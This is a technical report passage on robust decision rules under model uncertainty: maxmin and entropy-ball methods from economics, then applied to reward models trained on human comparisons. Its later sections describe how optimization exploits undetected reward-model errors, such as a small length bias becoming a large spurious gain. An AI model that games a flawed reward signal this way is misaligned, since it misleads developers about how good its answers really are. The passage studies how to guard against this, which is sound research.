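### Should a policymaker use maxmin at all?

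In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Sims argued that economists had confused describing behaviour with recommending it. Maxmin may describe shoppers buying a washing machine, or even a whole private sector, but a central bank has the time and staff to do better. He saw no reason to recommend that policymakers violate the sure-thing principle, and he pointed out that someone who applies maxmin separately to each choice can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

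For example, suppose a woman betting on Ellsberg's urn pays $1 to bet on red instead of black, and another $1 to bet on black or yellow instead of red or yellow, with one draw settling both bets. Her two bets together pay $100 whatever the colour, but so would the two she gave up, so she has spent $2 for nothing. She loses the $2 only if she considers each choice separately, but a central bank that decides afresh each quarter does roughly that.

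This objection has less force against the rules that economists usually compute. Both monetary exercises above use multiplier preferences, which by Strzalecki's theorem obey the sure-thing principle as long as all the uncertainty is of one kind. Nobody with those preferences would pay for both bets. But the bank's doubts then become indistinguishable from extra risk aversion.

Sims wanted to keep maxmin as a quick way to produce a prior, a set of probabilities that a policymaker might hold before seeing the evidence. He thought the policymaker should then compare this prior with more direct attempts to state their beliefs, and drop it if it makes no sense. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed essentially the same test in his 1952 paper "Rational decisions", where a maxmin choice is reasonable if the least favourable prior is reasonable. The least favourable prior is the one that leaves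 the decision maker worst off even after choosing the best action for it. In well-behaved problems, that action is also the maxmin choice.

Good's test separates the cases in this section quite sharply. A sensible economist could believe Giordani and Söderlind's worst case, in which demand shocks keep 86 percent of their size instead of 80, but not an unexplained 8-point rise in unemployment that happens every quarter and goes unnoticed. Detection-error probabilities also rule out some implausible models, but a model can pass that check because the sample is short and still be absurd on other grounds, in which case Good's test would reject it.

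Barlevy notes that the test can't always be run. He borrows a puzzle about a hiker who knows that a straight road lies exactly one mile away, in an unknown direction. One path guarantees reaching the road within about 6.4 miles, the best guarantee of any path. But no probabilities for the road's direction make this path the shortest on average, so there is no prior to inspect. He suggests asking instead how steeply the hiker's dislike of walking must rise with distance to justify the path.

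Giordani and Söderlind present Hansen and Sargent's case for maxmin as starting from the difficulty of forming a prior, since a real economy is so complex that nobody could list every possible model, let alone give each a probability. This argument has some merit, because a set defined by its distance from a baseline contains many models that nobody has thought of. Lars Svensson objected that very unlikely models at the edge of the set can determine the policy. Hansen and Sargent respond by using detection-error probabilities to choose θ, which Giordani and Söderlind think usually makes the planner "cautious rather than foolish".

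Barlevy adds that a policy suited to the worst case also does nearly as well in cases close to it, and that disliking unknown odds is not an error for economists to correct. But he notes that Gilboa and Schmeidler showed only that maxmin is coherent for someone with certain preferences, which gives a policymaker without those preferences no reason to adopt it. That seems right, so Sims's first objection ends in a disagreement about preferences.

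### What the sets leave out

A 2023 criticism is that standard robust rules protect only against errors that are uncorrelated from one period to the next. It compares a robust controller with one who believes each error carries over into the next by a factor φ. When both face the same error and value the future in the same way, they make the same decisions only if φ = 0. In a further calculation, letting errors carry over does not help the hypothetical opponent who chooses them in robust control.

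The worst-case errors in these models are correlated, so this criticism is wrong. It would be damaging if it were correct, because bad events often come in sequences. The household's opponent chooses a v proportional to the household's marginal utility, which changes slowly, and the central bank's opponent chooses one proportional to shocks that last for many quarters. The first calculation adds a φ to the robust controller's valuation of the future, which already allows for later errors, so it counts them twice. The second shows only that the opponent had already picked the best errors for its purpose, so any change does worse.

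Sims's other objection is much harder to answer. He thought the robust-control papers on monetary policy dealt with minor errors and left out the major ones. They allowed for wrong coefficients in equations that approximate the economy near its normal state. He thought economists were far more ignorant about whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, and about whether falling prices could get out of a central bank's control once interest rates were near zero. None of the three papers he examined allowed for a floor on interest rates. The Federal Reserve's rate came within a quarter of a point of zero in December 2008.

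No choice of θ would have helped, because in Giordani and Söderlind's exercise the opponent can act only through the shocks, and the model has no floor on the interest rate. A smaller θ makes the bank guard against more persistent shocks, but never against being unable to lower its rate. Sims worried that the word "robust" would make this worse, since a bank that believes it has dealt with model uncertainty may pay less attention to possibilities its method cannot represent. The ten variants of a delivery reward in the factory example fail in the same way, because none of them includes damage.

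Sims included the objective in his list of fixed assumptions. All three papers penalize output above its normal level as much as output below it, and assume that an economy with no inflation and no shocks is already at its best. Sims doubted both assumptions. The later exercises also keep the weights the same in every model the bank considers, at 0.5 on the output gap and 0.2 or 0.05 on the interest rate, so they allow for uncertainty about how the economy works but not about what the bank should aim for.

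## Investors who choose which rival models to fear

A set of every model within some relative entropy of the baseline includes rivals based only on their distance from it. This rule is too coarse for an investor who suspects a particular flaw in the baseline, such as slumps that end too soon. In *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty*, Hansen and Sargent (2016) let the investor name the rival models that worry her. They then build a set that contains those rivals and the models close to them, but not every model equally far from the baseline.

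### Tilting the entropy measure

In their baseline, American consumption grows by 0.499 percent a quarter on average, plus a component X that moves up in booms and down in slumps:

dX = −κX dt + 0.195 dW

Here dW is a random shock over a short time dt, and κ is the rate at which booms and slumps fade. Data from 1948 to 2015 give a κ of 0.169 per quarter, so a slump is half gone after about four quarters. The investor fears that the true rate is a lower number, κ̃, which would make slumps last longer.

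As in the household's problem, an imagined opponent can shift the mean of the shocks by v standard deviations. To make X fade at rate κ̃, the opponent needs a shift of

v = (0.169 − κ̃) · X / 0.195

This is zero when growth is at its average and increases with the size of the boom or slump. An ordinary entropy budget caps the discounted average of v². Under that cap the opponent does most harm with a constant downward shift, which leaves κ unchanged, so the investor never plans for longer slumps. Hansen and Sargent instead give the opponent an allowance that depends on X:

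discounted average of ( v² − γX² ) ≤ 0

The average is taken under the rival model. If γ = ((0.169 − κ̃)/0.195)², the rival with κ̃ meets the limit exactly and belongs to the set. The set also includes any rival whose κ stays between κ̃ and the value equally far above 0.169, even if κ changes over time. Because the condition restricts an average rather than each moment, the set also includes unnamed models that are close enough to any named rival strictly inside that range.

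### Fixing the size by how fast errors fall

The investor still has to choose γ. Hansen and Sargent do this with Chernoff entropy, the rate at which the errors of a likelihood-ratio test fall as the sample grows. The calculation is short for a constant shift v. Let L be the log of the likelihood ratio of the rival to the baseline after T quarters. If the baseline is true, the test goes wrong when L is positive. In that case e^(sL) is above 1 for any s between 0 and 1, so the chance of an error is at most

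E[ e^(sL) ] = e^(−s(1−s)v²T/2)

This is smallest at s = ½, where it equals e^(−v²T/8), so the Chernoff entropy of the shift is v²/8 per quarter. The chance of an error in the other direction falls at the same rate. Dividing ln 2, or 0.693, by this rate gives the half-life, the number of extra quarters needed to halve the chance of an error.

Chernoff entropy is awkward to use inside a decision problem, so Hansen and Sargent use the tilted set to find the worst case and Chernoff entropy to check it. They adjust γ, much as the earlier studies adjusted θ, until the half-life of the worst-case model reaches a target. For comparison with the postwar consumption studies, the last column of the table gives the detection-error probability p, over the 269 quarters of data, of a constant shift with the same half-life.

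| Target half-life | Lowest κ allowed | Worst-case κ | Worst-case long-run growth a year | Comparable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubts | 0.169 | 0.169 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 120 quarters | 0.066 | 0.134 | 0.9% | 4% |
| 80 quarters | 0.052 | 0.122 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 60 quarters | 0.042 | 0.112 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The opponent never lowers κ as far as it could. It uses part of the allowance to push growth down steadily. The two distortions reinforce each other because each push affects growth for longer when κ is low.

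With a half-life of 80 quarters, another 20 years of data would halve the investor's chance of confusing the models, and the sample already covers more than three such half-lives. The comparable p of 1.5 percent is lower than the 3 percent that was hard to defend for the postwar consumer, and a p of 10 percent would need a half-life of about 230 quarters. Naming the rivals makes the investor's fear more specific, but at these settings the fear is also much stronger.

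The tilt does let the investor cover the chosen rival models without adding as many that are easy to detect. An ordinary entropy ball could be enlarged until it contained the whole tilted set, but its worst-case models would then have half-lives of 71, 43 and 30 quarters instead of 120, 80 and 60, so the investor would be guarding against models that could be detected from the data almost twice as fast.

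The tilt also makes the reward investors demand for uncertainty change with the economy, because the feared shift now depends on X. With a half-life of 80 quarters, the feared shift in the growth shock is 0.21 standard deviations when growth is at its baseline average, 0.29 when X is one standard deviation below that average, and 0.13 when X is one above. Under an ordinary entropy budget, the shift is the same in booms and slumps. Hansen and Sargent estimated the baseline without asset prices, so the rise in slumps follows from the model and was not fitted.

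Their second example uses business income and dividends as well as consumption, and is less convincing. The baseline κ is only 0.019, and without a limit the opponent would make it negative, so that slumps would grow instead of fading. They therefore impose a lowest allowed κ by hand. With a limit of 0.005 and a half-life of 80 quarters, consumption in the worst case eventually shrinks by 0.8 percent a year. At the same half-life, the rate is 0.7 percent with a limit of 0.0075 and 1.2 percent with a limit of 0.0025. This worst case seems to fail Good's test, which the paper quotes at its opening, because permanently shrinking American consumption is hard to see as a reasonable belief, however slowly the data would rule it out.

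### A radius set by two error rates

Hansen and Sargent need a worst-case model before they can measure its half-life, so they have to size the set again for each decision problem. Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, size the set first. Their investor imagines running a test T years from now and fears every model that the test would probably not rule out, so the size of the set depends only on the test.

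Suppose first that the rival shifts the mean of the shocks by a constant v. Add up the shocks over T years and divide by √T. The result is a normal variable with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 under the baseline and v√T under the rival. The investor accepts a chance α of rejecting a true baseline, so she rejects it when the result exceeds −Φ⁻¹(α), where Φ⁻¹(x) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability x. If the rival is true, she detects it with probability

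Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) + v√T )

This probability is the power of the test. It equals α when v is zero and rises with v. Let β be the chance of missing the rival that she is willing to tolerate. A rival is then plausible if the power is at most 1 − β, which means that v is at most

k = ( Φ⁻¹(1 − β) − Φ⁻¹(α) ) / √T

With the conventional α of 5 percent and β of 20 percent, the numerator is 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.48, so k is 0.248 over 100 years. If both error rates equal p, the formula becomes the one for detection-error probabilities, and the conventional pair corresponds to a p of about 11 percent. An investor who thinks one mistake is worse than the other can give them different rates, which a simple average of the two does not allow.

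A rival can also shift the shocks by amounts that vary at random. A shift that always pushes in the direction past shocks have taken, for example, spreads outcomes out instead of lowering their average. Balter and Pelsser prove that a constant shift of k is at least as easy to detect as any rival whose shift stays within k at every moment. The test's power is the expected value of a convex function of the likelihood ratio, so it is highest when the ratio is as volatile as the cap permits. Any rival in the set can accumulate at most ½k²T of relative entropy, or 3.08, which is close to the 3.3 for the postwar consumer at a p of 10 percent.

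They apply this to an investor who divides her wealth between shares and a safe asset. If shares return a premium m over the safe asset with a volatility of σ, and her relative risk aversion is γ, she puts the fraction

(m − σk) / (γσ²)

into shares, or nothing if this is negative. The table uses σ = 16 percent and γ = 1. Figures above 100 percent mean that she borrows to invest.

| Premium on shares | No doubts | T = 200 years | T = 100 years |
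|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 156% | 47% | 1.25% |
| 6% | 234% | 125% | 79% |

At a T of 100 years, the investor fears that the premium is 4 percentage points lower than she thinks, which would eliminate almost all of a 4 percent premium. In Balter and Pelsser's examples with T = 100, the penalty parameter that produces the same caution ranges from 0.98 to 1,240, depending on the premium and her risk aversion.

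The horizon T is the weak point. Balter and Pelsser interpret it as the time over which the investor expects no structural break in the economy. They leave past data out of the calculation because she has already used those data to fit the baseline. But she buys shares today, and evidence that will arrive over the next century cannot make a rival model less plausible now. With a 4 percent premium, she would hold no shares unless T exceeded about 98 years, and few investors expect any model of the stock market to last that long. T works better as a measure of how stable she thinks the world is than as the length of a test anyone will run.

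### Doubt among named models and doubt about all of them

An investor who names several models may be unsure which of them is right, or may suspect that none is exactly right. The rule of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, which uses several baseline models, allows for both doubts. They call models with a scientific or economic motivation "structured" and all others "unstructured". Unstructured models serve only to check how a decision would fare if the structured ones were somewhat wrong. When the penalty is relative entropy, the decision maker uses the multiplier formula from the household's problem to value an action under each structured model, then takes the lowest value.

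The coin bet that gains 40 or loses 20 shows how the two doubts combine. In this example, the named models are a coin that lands heads half the time and one that lands heads 40 percent of the time.

| Doubts | Value of the bet |
|---|---|
| None, fair coin only | 10 |
| Which of the two coins it is | 4 |
| Whether the fair coin is exactly right, θ = 100 | 5.6 |
| Both | −0.1 |

With either doubt alone, the decision maker still prefers the bet to doing nothing, but with both she refuses it, even though both named models favour it. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues classify people by whether they ever overrule their models in this way. They call a person neutral to misspecification if she always follows her named models when they agree about two actions, and they prove that within their family of criteria only plain maxmin over the named models meets this condition. People who also doubt the models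 still meet a weaker condition. If every named model makes one event at least as likely as another, they are at least as willing to bet on the first.

This separates two decisions about size that a single entropy ball merges. The list of named models can include a possibility far from the baseline, such as the interest rate floor that Sims complained was missing, while θ stays high enough to exclude other models equally far away. But the list can only include possibilities that someone has thought of.

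### Why updating a set can undo a plan

An investor who plans her whole life under one entropy budget considers the worst way an opponent could use that budget over her lifetime. If she gives the opponent a fresh budget each time she reconsiders, the worst case for her remaining years changes, and she may want to abandon the plan. The woman who refused free news about Ellsberg's urn had this problem, because learning that the ball was not yellow would have made her switch her bet from black to red.

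In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed solving this problem by enlarging the set until it is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with another member's probabilities for what follows always gives a model in the set. The worst case for the whole future is then the worst case at every step, so reconsidering later changes nothing.

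For the urn, the chance that the ball is not yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1. Given that it is not yellow, the chance of red also ranges from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set must include every combination of these chances, so the chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, even though everyone knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. The woman now bets on red both before and after the news, so she has no reason to refuse the news. But a bet on black or yellow, which wins with a known chance of 2/3, has a worst-case value of zero. The rectangular set makes her consistent by removing the preference that Ellsberg observed.

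Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probabilities a person considers possible from the set that represents her preferences, so they need not claim that the chance of red could be 1/9. Hansen and Sargent reject the remedy of enlarging the set until it is rectangular, because they want the worst case to be something a reasonable person could believe. They show that enlarging an entropy ball in this way would remove its limit. A shift of v that lasts for a short time u has a relative entropy of about ½v²u, so even a very large shift fits into a small ball if it is brief enough. A rectangular set that contains all these brief shifts must also contain the models that combine them in sequence, and therefore every model in their framework.

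The enlargement is already absurd with quarterly periods. At a p of 10 percent, the postwar consumer's budget is 3.3. The opponent could use all of it in any one quarter on a shift of 2.6 standard deviations, so a rectangular set would allow that shift in every quarter. Consumption would then fall by about 3 percent a year, and a year of data would be enough to rule out the model with an error rate of half a percent.

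Balter and Pelsser consider consistency over time a basic requirement of rational choice, and their set meets it. Their cap of k applies separately at every moment, so any combination of permitted shifts is also permitted. Hansen and Sargent object to enlarging an entropy ball, but their objection does not apply here because Balter and Pelsser do not start with one. However, the set excludes some rival models that are very hard to detect. For example, it excludes a shift of twice k that lasts a month, although a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect that shift less than 7 percent of the time. Excluding such shifts seems to matter less to an investor worried about a lasting error than to one worried about a brief shock. Hansen and Sargent's investor can still solve her problem step by step, as a game against the opponent, so inconsistency in Epstein and Schneider's sense does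 not stop her from finding a plan.

### A constraint combined with a penalty

Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) bring the same choices to statistics in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*. A researcher wants to estimate a quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, but fears that her model of the data is wrong. In the main example, two teams run an experiment. She is confident that team 1 followed the protocol but less sure about team 2, which may have assigned treatments or measured outcomes differently.

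A constraint alone could fix the distribution of team 1's data and allow anything for team 2's. The researcher would then treat it as equally plausible that team 2 did its job and that it invented its results. A penalty alone would treat errors by either team alike. Andrews and colleagues combine the two. If S is the set of distributions that respect what she trusts, and Q is her model, she judges an estimator by

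max over P in S of { E_P[loss] − θ · D(P‖Q) }

The opponent now raises a loss instead of lowering a utility, so the penalty has a minus sign. The criterion follows from one condition that links it to its two parts, the constraint and the penalty. The researcher prefers an uncertain loss to a certain one exactly when she can split each into two pieces such that someone with only the constraint prefers the first uncertain piece to the first certain piece, and someone with only the penalty prefers the second uncertain piece to the second certain piece.

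When S consists of distributions that keep certain averages at their model values, the opponent's problem reduces to a formula with one extra number for each average. Let φ be the vector of quantities whose averages must stay at zero. The value is

min over b of θ ln E_Q[ e^(loss/θ − b·φ) ]

and the researcher can compute it from her own model, without searching over rival distributions.

With large samples and squared-error loss, a researcher who imposes no constraint should use the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the observed data most probable under her model. This holds at every θ, so her degree of distrust makes no difference. It also holds if she fixes only the mean of the trusted averages. Her estimate changes once she also rules out distortions in how much those averages vary.

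In a simplified version of the two-team experiment, each team collects the same amount of data, each team's own estimate of the effect has variance s², and the opponent can distort only team 2's results. The combined estimate is a weighted average of the two teams' estimates. The weight on team 2 is 50 percent with no fear of misspecification, falls to 41 percent at θ = 2s² and 17 percent at θ = 0.4s², and approaches zero as θ does. Economists who doubt part of a model often estimate only from the parts they trust, and Andrews and colleagues conclude that this is inefficient unless the aversion to misspecification is extreme.

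The researcher may not know her θ, so Andrews and colleagues look for adaptive rules, which should perform nearly as well at each level of aversion as the rule designed for that level. In the simplified experiment, using team 1 alone always scores s², while the best rule for a known θ scores between s²/2 and s², so team 1 alone is never more than twice as bad as the best rule. Equal weights have no such guarantee, because their worst case becomes infinitely bad once θ falls to s²/2. For problems with one unknown parameter, one trusted average and squared error, Andrews and colleagues find that two simple classes of rules adapt almost as well as much more flexible ones. A researcher who uses an adaptive rule doesn't have to choose θ, but she still has to decide which team to trust.

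## Human comparisons: detection-error probabilities for two reward functions

Detection-error probabilities compare models by how probable each one makes the data. A reward function that scores one answer 3 and another 2 does not, on its own, assign probabilities to anything people will observe, so a likelihood-ratio test can't be applied to it. The test becomes possible with a model of how people choose, because the scores then imply how often people will prefer the first answer to the second.

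### From rewards to probabilities

Many developers of language models collect such choices. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward function to thousands of these comparisons and then trains the system to score highly on it, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual choice model is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) writes as

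P(first answer preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. The log-odds of preferring the first answer therefore equal the difference in reward:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = r₁ − r₂

Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3 percent. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them.

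Under this choice model, two reward functions give two probability models of the same comparisons, so the economists' test applies. No published study appears to have used detection-error probabilities in this way. The derivation below is this report's own and combines the test from the consumption studies with the Bradley–Terry model.

### The detection-error probability of a rival reward

Suppose that two reward functions disagree by d about the log-odds of every comparison, and that all the comparisons are close calls. In the simplest case they lie on either side of even. The baseline gives log-odds of −d/2 that the labeller prefers the first answer, and the rival gives +d/2. Each win for the first answer then multiplies the likelihood ratio of the rival to the baseline by e^(d/2), and each win for the second multiplies it by e^(−d/2). After N independent comparisons the log of the ratio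 is

L = (d/2) × (wins for the first answer − wins for the second)

If the baseline is true, the first answer wins with a probability of about ½ − d/8. Each comparison then adds −d²/8 to L on average, with a variance of about d²/4. Over N comparisons L has a mean of −Nd²/8 and a standard deviation of d√N/2, and for large N it is close to normal. These are the mean and standard deviation from the postwar consumer's test, with N in place of T and d/2 in place of the shift |w|, so the closed form derived there becomes

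p = Φ(−d√N / 4)

Take d = 0.2, where one reward function implies that labellers will prefer the first answer 47.5 percent of the time and the other 52.5 percent. With 100 comparisons p is 0.31, so the test does only moderately better than a coin toss. With 1,000 comparisons p is 0.06. Working backwards from p = 0.10 gives the largest disagreement that a developer would still guard against:

d = 5.13 / √N

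At 10,000 comparisons that is 0.051, or the difference between a 50 percent and a 51.3 percent chance.

If the disagreement between the two reward functions varies from one comparison to the next, d² becomes the average of the squared disagreements. Comparisons on which labellers mostly agree are less informative. The variance of a single choice is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when labellers split evenly but 0.09 when 90 percent of them agree, so such a comparison is only 36 percent as informative as an even one.

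### An error of ten words

The formula measures disagreement on the comparisons that the developer collected, but the trained system will produce other answers. Suppose that the reward function includes a weight on length, in units of 100 words, and that the two answers in each comparison differ by 10 words, or 0.1 units. A weight error of 0.51 then changes the log-odds of each comparison by 0.051, which passes the test at p = 0.10 with 10,000 comparisons. If training pushes the system to write answers 2,000 words longer, or 20 units, the same weight error becomes a reward error of about 10. Under the choice model, one reward function treats the longer answer as no better than the original, and the other implies that labellers would prefer it by odds of more than 20,000 to 1.

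The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, always at p = 0.10.

| Comparisons | Undetected error in log-odds, d | Undetected error in weight, per 100 words | Error in reward after 2,000 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.51 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The last column is the radius d multiplied by 200, because the policy changes length by 200 times as much as the compared pairs differed. The choice of p matters much less than this multiplier. With 10,000 comparisons, lowering p from 20 percent to 5 percent raises the final error from 6.7 to 13. Collecting pairs that differ by 100 words instead of 10 would cut a final error of 10 down to 1.

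Wider comparisons can be much more efficient. If labellers compare answers that differ by the full 2,000 words, the longer answer wins half the time under the first reward function and almost always under the second. The test then goes wrong only if the first is true and the longer answer wins every comparison. With three comparisons, p falls to 6 percent. This assumes that each extra 100 words is worth the same at any length, which is surely false, but without some such assumption the developer could learn nothing about long answers from the narrow comparisons.

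The shortfall that the postwar consumer feared also builds up over time, but each quarter adds an observation of the thing in doubt, so the evidence grows along with the harm. A system that learns to write longer answers produces no evidence about whether people like them unless someone keeps comparing the answers. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* addresses the same gap between training data and use, explaining that a reward model can have a low average error on its training distribution and still go badly wrong once a policy reaches regions that were rare in it.

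Optimization also favors features whose weights are overestimated. With 10,000 comparisons that each vary a feature by 0.1, the fitted weight on that feature has a standard error of 0.2. If there are 100 such features that people don't care about, the largest of their fitted weights will be about 0.5 on average, by chance. A policy that can raise any one of these features by 20 units will raise that one and appear to gain about 10 units of reward, when the true gain is zero.

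### Acting on the lowest plausible reward

Researchers in reward learning have approached the same danger through confidence sets, which are built to contain the true reward function with high probability. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. They fit the weights by maximum likelihood, and then keep every vector of weights θ that satisfies

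‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ f

Here θ̂ is the fitted vector, and Σ is the average of the squared feature differences (and their cross-products) in the comparisons. The left side is the typical disagreement between θ and θ̂ about the log-odds of a collected comparison. It is the d of the detection-error formula. For close calls, then, the economists' set and this confidence set have exactly the same shape, and they differ only in the radius, which is 5.13/√N in one and f in the other. (A small extra term, which Zhu and colleagues add to Σ, keeps the set bounded in directions that the comparisons never vary.)

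The policy that they recommend maximizes the lowest reward over the set. For a move x away from a reference answer, that lowest reward is

fitted gain − f × ‖Σ^(−1/2) x‖

The second term measures the size of the move relative to the spread of the comparisons. For 2,000 extra words, it is 200 times the radius, which is a deduction of 10 with the detection-error radius. A fitted weight of 0.3 gives an apparent gain of 6, so the lowest plausible gain is −4 and the policy does not change the length. With a fitted weight of 0.8, the gain would still be positive after the deduction.

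The reference answer is needed because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, so that as many answers as possible lie close to it. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about whole sequences of actions. Its confidence set measures uncertainty only about the difference in reward between two sequences, so the method always scores a policy against a reference policy.

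Caution of this kind has a proven advantage. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that picks the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the sample. The cautious policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. A simpler case shows why more data may not help. Suppose a bad answer, worth 2 less than the best one, is compared only once, against the best one. It has a 12 percent chance of winning. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward, because a higher reward makes that win more probable and no other comparison includes the bad answer. The policy then picks it, so the average loss is about 0.24 even if a million comparisons cover the other answers. *Sail into the Headwind* proves a result of this type for a family of widely used methods that train directly on preferences,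 and finds that one sample of a low-reward action can be enough to mislead them when the data cover the good actions well.

Later work often defines the set by likelihood instead of distance, so the reward need not be a weighted sum. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is within a threshold of the best fit. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) does this for language models, with a game between the policy and a reward model restricted to the set. The 2024 and 2025 papers both call the threshold a slack, ζ, and treat it as a parameter.

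Detection-error probabilities could set the slack. For close calls, a rival at distance d from the best fit has a log-likelihood lower by Nd²/8. At p = 0.10 this gap is 3.3 for any sample size, the same 27-to-1 evidence as against the postwar consumer's worst case. A p of 20 percent gives a slack of 1.4, and a p of 5 percent gives 5.4. A slack of 3.3 would be enough for the cautious policy to avoid the lucky bad answer, because the set would then include reward functions that place that answer as much as 3.2 below the best one.

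### The radius and the number of weights

The theory of these confidence sets fixes how quickly they shrink but hardly says how big they are. In Zhu and colleagues' paper the radius is

f = C √( (k + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

apart from the extra term, where k is the number of weights, δ is the accepted chance of missing the true reward, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The factor γ is the smallest value of P(1 − P) that the assumed limits on reward allow. If two answers can differ by 5 units of reward, γ is 0.0066 instead of 0.25, and the radius is 38 times as large as it would be for even calls. A developer who took the formula literally would have an extremely cautious policy, and one who treated the radius as adjustable would be back to choosing a number.

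Unlike the economists' rule, the formula depends on k, the number of weights. The detection-error radius is calculated for one rival at a time, so it stays at 5.13/√N whether the reward function has one weight or a thousand. But each fitted weight has its own error, and these errors add up. In large samples of close calls, the squared distance between the fitted and true weights, multiplied by N/4, follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The next table uses this distribution to show how often the economists' set would contain the true weights.

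| Number of weights | Chance that the set at p = 10% contains the true weights | p needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 16% |
| 5 | 75% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.25% |

With 20 weights, a second sample as large as the first would nearly always distinguish the true reward function from the fitted one. The set includes only reward functions that are hard to distinguish from the fitted one, so it leaves out the true one. The postwar consumer didn't have this problem because she doubted only one number, the average growth rate.

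This seems to be the most serious obstacle to carrying the rule over unchanged. Zhu and colleagues take the features from a language model with its last layer removed, which typically gives thousands of weights. The obstacle is smaller if real answers vary along only a few combinations of features, as they expect, or if the developer shrinks the weights towards zero when fitting them. It disappears if the developer chooses a single policy before collecting any data, because then only the error in that direction matters and the first row of the table applies. But training searches many directions and settles on whichever looks best, as in the example with 100 features, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once.

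The reward models in use are neural networks, for which even the shrinking is in doubt. When the reward is a curved function of its parameters, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a curvature term that does not vanish with more data, and they leave open whether it can be removed. They also note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a network. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that a penalty it applies during training is equivalent to planning for the worst reward in a confidence region, but the argument assumes a linear reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism helps pick the best of several sampled answers, but only in linear and two-layer settings that it describes as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language.

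*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that a network that outputs one score per answer gives no measure of its uncertainty, and suggests either training several networks or treating the last layer in a Bayesian way. *RewardUQ* (2026) says the resulting upper and lower bounds should be well calibrated against the true preference probabilities. That requirement is sensible, but a bound can meet it on pairs of answers that differ by ten words and still give no protection against an answer with 2,000 extra words.

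### When the choice model is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Suppose labellers slightly favour longer answers because they look thorough, although the extra words have no value. If ten more words raise the chance of winning from 50 to 51.3 percent, the fitted weight on length will settle at about 0.51. With a million comparisons, the set at p = 0.10 runs from 0.46 to 0.56. The cautious policy adds its 2,000 words with an apparent guarantee of at least 9 units of reward, but the true gain is zero. More data makes this worse, because the set narrows around the wrong weight. The economists' rule of letting doubts fade as the record grows relies on the baseline being right in the limit, and that assumption fails when the choice model is biased.

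Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, construct small biases in human behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They put more weight on their second result, that under assumptions they consider reasonable the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. Proportional errors can still be large. In the length example, each 0.01 of bias in the log-odds becomes 0.1 in the weight and 2 units of reward after the policy has moved. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a related task, inferring rewards from behaviour instead of comparisons, where very mild misspecification can produce very large errors.

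Statisticians can test the choice model, which implies that log-odds add up. If labellers prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 60 percent of the time, they must prefer A to C 69 percent of the time. If a large sample shows 60 percent instead, no reward function fits it. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, develop a test of whether a set of comparisons could come from any Bradley–Terry model. The test is worth running before anyone trusts a set built on that model. It cannot catch the leaning towards length, though, because choices biased in that way fit the model with a different reward function. To detect that bias, a developer would need other evidence, such as slower and better-informed judgments on a sample of the same pairs.

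The form of the labels can also cause problems. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that training on hard labels treats a preference held with 51 percent confidence like one held with 99 percent confidence, which worsens calibration. Repeated independent labels on the same pair would recover the difference, because they would split on the close call but not on the clear one. If the same careful person labels each pair only once, the labels do not behave like random draws from the model, and N overstates the evidence.

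### How far to optimize on a given amount of data

Instead of sizing a set of rewards, a developer can limit how far the policy may move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how that limit should grow with the number of comparisons. They measure the move by K, the relative entropy of the trained policy from the reference policy, which is the system's behaviour before optimization. In their model each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and any one prompt makes a share a of all answers relevant. The average gain in true reward is then at most

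σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2aN) } )

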